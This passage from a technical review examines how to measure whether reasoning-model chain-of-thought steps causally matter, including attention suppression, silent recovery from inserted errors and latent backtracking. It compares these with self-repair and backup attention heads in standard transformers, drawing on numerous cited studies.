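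The test can also miss a real link. If the model could multiply 14 by 12 internally, it might predict 168 just as confidently with step 3 blocked, even if it had taken the number from that step in the original run. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use a sentence. A large effect is more informative, but Bogdan and colleagues warn that blocking a sentence gives the model unnatural input, which could disturb its predictions for other reasons.

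They therefore compared the results with resampling, which doesn't have this problem. The two measures of how strongly one sentence affects another were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, whereas suppression is meant to isolate direct ones. Still, a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. This suggests that the methods share some signal, but it doesn't confirm any particular link.

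### What the block leaves in place

Attention suppression blocks access to a sentence, but later sentences may repeat its content. In the binary-digits trace, sentences 33, 35 and 39 repeat the 419,430 from sentence 32, so the model can still read the number when a researcher blocks sentence 32. Bogdan and colleagues found links from sentence 32 to the later decision to check the calculation and to the confirmation that it was correct, so the block had some effect. But blocking sentence 32 cannot show how much the later reasoning depended on the number itself.

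A version of the block that takes less compute lets even more of the step's content through. A Transformer stores vectors, called keys and values, for each token it processes, and uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* sets the attention from a target token to one earlier step to zero, but keeps the stored keys and values of the steps in between. The model computed these while it could still attend to the blocked step, so they may carry that step's content even where the words don't repeat it. The paper describes this as an approximation that neglects second-order effects, which could be large in a trace that keeps building on its own results. *OBC-Prune* (2026) avoids the problem by rerunning the model from the blocked sentence onwards, so that only the later words can preserve the sentence's content. It also corrects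 for early sentences having more later tokens to influence.

Another remedy is to block a result together with the place where the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied written addition in three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that writes visible reasoning without a separate thinking trace. Dalton blocked single statements and also "carry episodes", each made up of the statement that computes a carry and the one that uses it. The models then continued from a shared opening, and Dalton counted how often the corresponding answer digit changed. In the theatre trace, this would mean blocking steps 3 and 4 together, but the copies in steps 6 and 7 would remain if the researcher kept the rest of the text.

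In a separate test on fixed text, after the final stage of reinforcement learning, carry-related statements influenced the model's later predictions more than random controls did. Dalton notes that this influence need not affect accuracy. The model from the intermediate stage, which was trained on preferences between answers, was similarly sensitive to these statements but gained less accuracy from its reasoning.

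### Heads that return to the same sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences without blocking anything. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. They measured this concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis *receiver heads*.

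The heads' kurtosis scores were fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between scores from one half of the problems and scores from the other. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with a mean pairwise correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads. They gave the most attention to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

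Attention weights alone don't show that the model used what it attended to. A sentence's receiver-head score had a mean rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in resampling, and 0.19 with its effect under attention suppression. Self-checks attracted a lot of attention but had fairly low counterfactual importance. The checks may have been redundant, meaning that the model read them but would have reached the same answer without them, or the attention to them may have made no difference to the model's output.

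A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences share attention with more earlier text, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises them. Bogdan and colleagues saw no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Leaving out pairs of nearby sentences removes only part of the effect of closeness, although their exploratory checks did not find that position invalidated the results.

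*ATTNPO* (2026) links attention more directly to outcomes. While a model writes its final solution, some heads in the middle and later layers attend more to essential steps than to redundant ones. Removing the 30% of steps with the highest attention scores reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, while removing the 30% with the lowest scores had little effect. However, the high-scoring steps may include sentences that only state the result.

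Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a step belongs to the core or is removable, using only activations from the step itself, which don't depend on anything the model writes later. The probes were right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the text, was right at most 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. To produce the training labels, the search first discards steps with little influence on the answer and labels them removable. It then discards further steps that had some influence but that the model can do without. These steps matter most here, but they get no label. The probes may therefore distinguish core steps from steps with little influence, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they can identify a step that the model used but could have replaced.

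### A right answer after reasoning that stays wrong

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied how models recover from errors they never correct in their traces. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, they had GPT-5 begin a solution, make an arithmetic error in the first suitable calculation, and stop there. They placed this text at the start of a reasoning model's trace and had the model finish the trace and then write its final answer. They graded the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

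In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. The largest model, R1-32B, continued from this error and ended its trace with earnings of $20, but gave the correct final answer, $18.

The table shows how often a wrong conclusion in the trace preceded a right final answer on GSM8K. The R1 models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The last four columns show variants that test other explanations.

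| Model | Error inserted | No error inserted | Newly written problems | Question hidden | Told to use its thinking | Trace ends at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 0.2% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 1.9% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 0.5% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 0.5% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

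On MATH-500, the main rates for the R1 models were 41 to 58%. For Qwen3-4B, the paper gives 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another. The R1 models corrected fewer than 6% of the errors within their GSM8K traces, while Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally and correct it after the trace ends, which they call a hidden critique ability. They also infer from the low rates without inserted errors that models seldom use this ability on their own mistakes. Those rates are lower partly because there were fewer wrong traces to recover from, but judging from their GSM8K figures, only 5 to 11% of those wrong traces preceded a right answer.

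A difference in difficulty could explain the rest. The inserted errors affect sums the model can normally do, whereas its own errors come mostly from problems that are hard for it. A model that solved every problem again in its final answer would therefore recover often from inserted errors and rarely from its own, even if it detected none of them.

### Memory or a second solution

The models might have memorised the answers, since GSM8K and MATH-500 are public. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 change the names, numbers and setting of each GSM8K problem while keeping its structure. Recovery remained common on the new problems, which is good evidence against memorisation.

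The other explanation, that the models ignore the corrupted trace and solve the problem again in the final answer, is harder to rule out. Phan and colleagues tested it by hiding the question, so that the model had only the trace to work from, and separately by making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Recovery became less common in both tests but remained frequent for the larger models, which the researchers took as evidence against the explanation.

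The sample answers suggest that the model recalculated the answer instead of copying it from the trace. After the trace about the ducks, it wrote out a complete new solution, with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18. It could do this with the question hidden because the trace still contained the 16, the 3, the 4 and the $2, and only the sum was wrong. The opening phrase doesn't force a model to copy either, since R1-32B redid the same calculations after writing it. The recovery was silent only in the sense that the model didn't mention the error.

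For three of the four models, recovery rates were highest in the variant where the trace ended at the error. Phan and colleagues read this as even stronger self-correction, but solving the problem again should also be easier when the trace doesn't contain a complete wrong solution. The variant also shows that cutting off a trace doesn't stop the reasoning if the model can still write out its working in the answer. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) examines the related question of whether models use an inserted end-of-thinking marker to switch from reasoning to answering.

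A stricter test would require the model to give only the number, without any working. The researcher could also block attention from the answer to the question and to the inputs in the trace, but keep the stored values for the rest of the trace, which the model computed while it could still attend to the question. If the model still answered $18 after writing $20, it had probably worked out the right amount while it was writing the wrong one. The incomplete block from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* would be an advantage here, because the aim is to find out whether those stored values contain a hidden correction.

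### The critique vector

To find an internal mechanism, Phan and colleagues compared two runs that reached the right answer for each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions, one with a correct trace and one with a corrupted trace. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted the mean for the correct traces from the mean for the corrupted ones. They call the result the *critique vector*. When they projected it onto the model's vocabulary, the highest-scoring words included "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B.

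A linear probe separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, but it could have been detecting the corrupted text instead of the recovery. Phan and colleagues therefore applied it to runs with corrupted traces and wrong final answers. In the main setting, it classified 64 to 68% of these runs as recoveries. The researchers regard this as close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a probe that detected only recovery should classify almost none of them that way. New probes trained only on corrupted runs distinguished recoveries from failures well. But their input was still the final answer, which differs from the trace's result after a recovery and usually repeats it after a failure. The probes may have detected this difference in the finished text, not the process that led to it.

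Adding the critique vector to the model's activations while it writes gives more direct evidence. On the GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when the researchers added the vector, and fell to just above 50% when they subtracted it. Adding it also helped all four models find errors in other people's solutions, by about five percentage points on one benchmark. Adding the model's input vector for the word "wrong" as a control had no consistent effect. These results are stronger evidence than Jia and Mu obtained by adding single probe directions to a standard model.

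The vector therefore seems to affect how readily a model finds and corrects errors. The accuracy figures don't show that *silent* recovery works this way, because they count every right answer, however the model reached it. In one example, the model with the added vector wrote "Wait, 5 × 8 is actually 40, not 30" in its trace and then corrected the result. To support the proposed mechanism, the researchers would need to report how the vector changes the rate of right answers when the error is never corrected in the trace.

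### Where a corrupted step stops mattering

A step may affect the model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer itself. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They corrupt one step, cut the chain after it, and compare the margin of the right answer over its strongest competitor:

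LD = (highest logit of a right answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

S is the typical spread of the model's logits and is meant to make different models comparable. An NLDD of 100 means the corruption removed the whole margin, zero means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made the model more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three standard models, none specially trained in long reasoning, on 100 examples each of bracket matching, logical deduction with invented categories (PrOntoQA) and GSM8K. On GSM8K, the mean NLDD was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. The *reasoning horizon* is the step, excluding the first, whose corruption has the largest average effect. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little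 or do harm. The table gives their step numbers and percentages calculated from them.

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine positions fall between 70 and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there is nothing after it whose influence could decay. (The text also gives GSM8K chains six steps instead of eight, which would move those percentages up.)

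Redundancy could explain much of the decay that remains. The theatre trace contains the right answer from step 4 onwards. If a researcher changes the 130 in step 7 to 120 and cuts the trace there, the model can still get 130 from step 4. The corruption may then have little effect, even if the model used step 7 when it originally wrote step 8. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model relied little on a step or that earlier steps were already sufficient. The horizon may therefore mark the point where the chain first contains enough to answer the question, much like the shortest sufficient opening that Zhai and colleagues looked for.

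This explanation is incomplete, because a right value earlier in the text helps only if the model relies on it over a wrong value that comes later. Garcia found that small models often rely on the later, wrong value. The measure may also miss some late errors, because Ye and colleagues score only the first token of the answer for GSM8K. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, an error that changes the answer from 30 to 32 leaves that token the same. An early error has more chance to grow before it reaches the answer, so this scoring could make late steps look less important than they are.

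A researcher could test for redundancy directly by recording the model's confidence under three conditions: with the correct chain cut just before a step, with it cut just after the step, and with the corrupted step in place of the correct one. If confidence is already high before the step, a low score for the step is weak evidence of whether the model used it in the original run.

On PrOntoQA, Gemma's accuracy was 99%, but its mean NLDD was −52, so the corrupted chains made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that the written chain distracted it. But one of their corruptions turns "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative sentence might make "False" a more likely reply. Separate results for questions whose answer is "True" and those whose answer is "False" would help show whether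 this happened.

### Backtracking without text

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by repeatedly passing its internal state through the same four layers. Training used varying numbers of passes, so the model can answer after any pass. Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions and read the probability of each option after every pass. They counted backtracking when one option led for at least three passes and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer.

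When all the wrong options were plausible, the model backtracked in 32% of instances. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first settled on fish and then changed to echinoderm. The model also took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated. In 72% of reversals, the option it abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the chance rate should be one in three.

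The study describes backtracking as error correction because instances with a reversal were 34% more accurate than those without one. However, only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer, so the model often replaced one wrong answer with another. The study also did not test what happens when reversals are prevented, so the comparison doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy.

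Ordinary reasoning models don't loop through their layers in this way, and the study covers only one small model. It still shows that backtracking doesn't require words like "Wait". A researcher who finds no written correction after an edit therefore can't rule out that the model considered the wrong value and rejected it. Huginn's intermediate answers are easy to read because training prepared the model to answer after any pass. Most models lack this training, so researchers have to infer intermediate answers with probes.

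### Null results inside the network

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues could read the depth of nested brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although the model answered none of the bracket questions correctly. Dalton could read the carries in addition problems about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. Dalton then tried to change the carries, where a successful change would alter one digit of the answer and leave the others as they were. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems succeeded in 1.6% of 64 cases at the earliest training stage and 12.5% at the last, while replacing whole activations at a chosen layer never succeeded.

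These failures are as hard to interpret as an unchanged answer after a deleted sentence. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread across many places or stored in a form that the methods cannot isolate, but the interventions may also have targeted the wrong location. If the model stores copies of the same carry in several places, changing one copy may have no effect even though the model uses them all.

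Bogdan and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they disabled attention heads. The model normally solved 64% of their test problems. Disabling 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whether or not these were receiver heads. With 512 disabled, accuracy fell to 28% for receiver heads and 37% for a control set with the same number of heads from each layer, which included some receiver heads in late layers. This suggests that receiver heads matter more than other heads, but the difference appeared only when more than a quarter of the model's heads were disabled. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for the damage. The model was free to keep writing in this test, so it may have recovered later in its text, or the remaining heads may have compensated within a forward pass.

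## Backup attention heads in standard models compared with recovery in written reasoning

Researchers had already seen attention heads compensate for one another in standard models that write no reasoning. They call this *self-repair*, where later components change their output and make up for an ablated component within the same forward pass. Researchers can also measure self-repair, but recovery in written reasoning is harder to measure.

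### Direct and total effects

A Transformer keeps a running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token. Each layer contains attention heads and an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into logits for the possible next tokens.

Because the final stream is a sum, each component contributes its own share to a logit. This share is the component's *direct effect*. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when a researcher removes the component and lets the later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. After they ablate it, the logit falls by only 0.2, so

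self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Someone who measured only the total effect would credit the head with two fifths of what it contributed.

The theatre trace allows a roughly similar comparison. The 120 that follows a corrupted 158 shows the error's effect on the next step, while the total effect on the answer is zero if the model then corrects itself. But subtracting one effect from the other doesn't give the size of the recovery, because steps don't add up to an answer the way components add up to a logit.

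### Backup name movers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, which averaged 3.56. Three late heads, called *name movers*, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to.

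To check for further copies of the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the right name. Wang and colleagues called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong name.

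Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the full model and their 26-head explanation differently. The worst set produced a gap of 87% of the original logit difference, so the explanation was incomplete even with the backup heads included.

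### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with the one it had produced on a different prompt, repeated this with 15 prompts, and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation.

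In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

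McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how a component can have a total effect of zero. Let u be the input, let x be an early component that normally equals u, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

In *erasure*, f = −x, so a later component always cancels the early one and y is 0. In McGrath and colleagues' version of *self-repair*, f is 0 while x = u and becomes u when a researcher sets x to zero, so y is u either way. Ablating x therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases. Erasure resembles Hall's hiker, who ducks only because the boulder is coming. Self-repair resembles the second assassin, who shoots only if the first does not. McGrath and colleagues suggest using Halpern's work on actual causality to decide which component to credit.

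### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of the two negative name movers across ordinary web text. The head lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

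Negative heads also produce self-repair without any backup heads. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so the logit of "Mary" falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared every later head's direct effect before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Backup heads work differently. The name movers normally reduce the backup heads' attention to the copied name, so this attention rises when the name movers are removed. But when McDougall and colleagues edited the name out of the signal reaching the backup heads, most of the heads responded almost as before. They must therefore detect the loss partly through something else, which the researchers did not identify.

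### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used the kind of text that models train on instead of narrow tasks. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for the smaller models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, self-repair could be negligible on one token and more than make up for the ablation on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction.

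Some of the repair came from the final rescaling. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, S. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, from S to S′, which magnifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale produces almost all of the repair in the earlier example, without any later head or neuron changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another, so the figure is best treated as rough.

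A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining repair. Most of them had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In one Pythia model, no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not simply list the repairing neurons and disable them.

To explain why repair happens, Rushing and Nanda propose that many layers refine a rough guess held in the residual stream. In their account, an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do it does so and writes a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains and a later head can do the task. Regeneration in a trace is similar. Step 2 of the theatre trace says that a total is needed, and that statement remains after someone removes step 3.

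Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the idea, including their impression that models don't repair the loss of *induction heads*, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the models' gain on repeated random text. The small loss in GPT-2-large may not be due to repair, since other heads could already have been contributing to the gain before the ablation. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, while ablating an equally large set of the remaining heads removed 2.9%.

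### Does anything switch on?

The name "backup" suggests a component that waits for a failure. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the response is already there in the intact model. Instead of removing a component, the paper varies the strength of its signal, λ, in four models that judge statements true or false. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. For a later component r, the contribution to the verdict is approximately

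E(λ) = own + γλ

where own and γ are constants for that component. (The full version allows a different intercept for true and for false statements.) A component that switched on only after a failure would give a bend instead of a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The paper calls components with a negative slope *counterweights*. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

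The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that each of these components opposed the answer beforehand. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight, but ablating the signal would make it look like a dormant backup taking over. The intercept therefore matters as much as the slope. Both kinds of component may well exist, as McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

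The same paper attributes at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures can be right, because the paper's interventions replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measure the mechanisms together. They ablate the heads that retrieve the right name and write

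H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost, and H is the actual fall in the logit difference. R is the released suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, repair totaled 0.97 logits, with 0.51 from B, 0.32 from R and 0.14 from N.

They then compared six Pythia models after similar amounts of damage. In two further conditions, they held selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, first the backup heads alone, then the backup and copy-suppression heads together. The shares restored are calculated from their figures.

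| Model | Direct loss D | Actual fall H | Share restored | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with both kinds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 0.878 | 1.018 |

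The three smallest models more than made up for the loss, and the two largest restored about a third of it. The backup heads still mattered in the 12-billion-parameter model, where holding them fixed increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70%. They ablated whole layers during factual recall, whereas Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads in the task with two names.

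### Four remedies

The simplest way to avoid compensation by backup heads is to measure each head's direct effect on the output in the intact model. This works for heads that write straight to the output, but it misses the influence of heads that act through others, such as those in GPT-2 small that steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name. Measuring direct effects would also miss most of a plan's influence in a reasoning trace, since nearly all of it passes through the steps that carry out the plan.

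Another remedy is to ablate a component and hold later components at their original outputs. If a researcher freezes everything after the ablated component, including the rescaling, the total effect equals the direct effect. Freezing only the backups still lets the component's usual indirect effects occur, much as Halpern's definition holds selected facts at their actual values. But the result depends heavily on what else can still change. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, holding both kinds of head produced a fall of 1.77, twice the direct loss, so it isn't a corrected measure of the ablated heads' contribution.

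Researchers can also ablate components in groups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a known primary set, remove it, and measure how much more every other component now matters:

growth of u = size of u's effect with the primary set removed − size of u's effect with it present

In Gong and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, about 11%. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94.1% figure dropped to about 40%, so the method wasn't just detecting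 heads that respond to any disturbance.

They also prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method avoids this problem but must start from a primary set. If a researcher removes one of three interchangeable components, either of the remaining two can compensate for the other, so neither shows any growth.

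*Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the total effects of all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) show in *AtP\** that self-repair can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 0.50 and an indirect effect of −0.45, for a true total of 0.05. If the gradient exaggerates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.50 − 0.495 = 0.005, a tenth of the true value.

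Their correction, *GradDrop*, repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and then averages the absolute values. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives 0.50. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.005. The formula divides by 11 to allow for the component's own layer, so the estimate becomes

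(0.50 + 10 × 0.005) / 11 = 0.05

The exact match with the true total is a coincidence of these numbers. Kramár and colleagues separately correct for attention weights near their limits, where gradients are unreliable. Neither correction removes self-repair, because the method still estimates the total effect. After ranking the components, Kramár and colleagues check the top ones by replacing their outputs. A component whose loss the model repaired completely would fail that check.

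### The two kinds of recovery side by side

| | Self-repair in a standard model | Recovery in written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happens | Later layers of the same forward pass | Later text, or a later forward pass with no written sign |
| Room to recover | The layers that remain | As much text as the model may write |
| Same result each time | Yes, for the same input and replacement output | No, rollouts differ |
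| Readable | No, researchers have to measure contributions to logits | Partly: corrections and repeated steps are visible, silent recovery is not |
| Rewarded by training | Not directly, apart from dropout | Yes in reasoning models, when it leads to a right answer |
| Completeness | From about a third of the lost logit to more than all of it | From 12% to 96% right answers after inserted errors, in two studies of Gemma models on GSM8K |
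| Remedy with most promise for traces | Ablating the component with its backups | Removing every copy of the content and keeping it from returning |

The difference in training probably matters most for interpreting null results. McGrath and colleagues point out that a model in use never undergoes the kind of ablation they performed, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which makes robustness useful at that stage. Other self-repair, such as the rescaling, may be a by-product. A reasoning model, by contrast, makes real mistakes during training, and reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right answer anyway. Written recovery is therefore part of the skill it learns, so there is no reason to expect it to be weak or incidental.

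However, that reward applies to the model's own errors, and a researcher's edits may look quite different. QwQ recovered far more often when the corrupted opening was its own than when another model had written it. Written recovery does not require such training, since the large standard models that Silver and colleagues tested also corrected many inserted errors.

Written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recover than backup heads do, but that is not always enough. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave code-writing models five passes to repair programs that incorrect instructions had corrupted. Most problems with leftover errors stayed unsolved, even for models with thinking switched on, and most successes came in the first two passes. These passes were successive repairs of a program, not steps within one reasoning trace, but they show that a corrupted program can stay broken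 after repeated attempts to fix it.

Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is incomplete. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects seldom changes which ones look important. This is less reassuring for trace studies, because recovery often restores the whole answer. A final answer is also a much coarser measure than a logit. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues removed heads whose direct contribution exceeded the entire logit difference, yet the correct name still had the higher logit on average. The logits showed both the damage and the repair, which trace studies miss if they record only final answers.

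Self-repair is more predictable than written recovery, because repeating a forward pass with the same ablation gives the same logits. The variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda describe is across tokens, and replacing outputs with those from random other prompts adds more. In a written trace, the same edit can lead to a correction in one rollout and a wrong answer in the next, so a single continuation is weak evidence of how often the model recovers.

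### Which remedies carry over

Holding a network's later layers fixed and keeping the text that follows a deleted step both preserve output produced while the removed part was still there. In the network, the frozen outputs and the ablated head's own output add together, so removing the head's share still shows up as a loss. In a trace, the loss may not show up at all, because the later text already contains the 168 and the 130, and one copy can stand in for another. The model's response isn't frozen either, because the model processes the shortened trace in new forward passes and can draw on whatever copy is left.

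Attention suppression comes closer to measuring a sentence's direct effect because it blocks the sentence at the point where the model would use it, but the model can still attend to later copies of the content.

Gong and colleagues' approach transfers more easily. In the theatre trace, a researcher would remove step 3 and every later copy of its result, then test whether deleting the check in step 6 matters more than it did before. For a 144-sentence trace with one sentence in the primary set, this takes two tests for each of the other 143 sentences plus two shared reference tests, or 288 forced answers before any repeated sampling, compared with the two million needed for precise Shapley values.

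The test would separate the check from an idle remark such as step 1. It wouldn't show whether step 4 took its total from step 3 or from somewhere else. It also covers only backups already in the text. If the model may continue writing, it can produce a new backup, so repeated resampling has no close equivalent in work on attention heads.

Gradients carry over less well to written reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues used them on finished traces to decide which steps to remove first, but a gradient computed on fixed text cannot reflect what the model would have written instead, and most recovery in long traces depends on that alternative text. Cancellation is a problem in written reasoning too. A step can supply a useful number and also prompt a check that goes wrong, and the two effects may nearly cancel in the final accuracy. Blocking the later check would reveal the step's contribution,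 just as blocking one layer does in GradDrop.

### Measuring both in one model

No study seems to have measured both kinds of recovery separately in the same reasoning model, though one may exist because the literature is growing so fast. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) disables random sets of four, six or all eight heads in a layer while a model processes corrupted inputs, to test whether the model's repair of those inputs depends on particular heads. However, it corrupts the input rather than reasoning that the model wrote itself. Bogdan and colleagues ablated heads in a reasoning model as it wrote, but they measured only its final accuracy.

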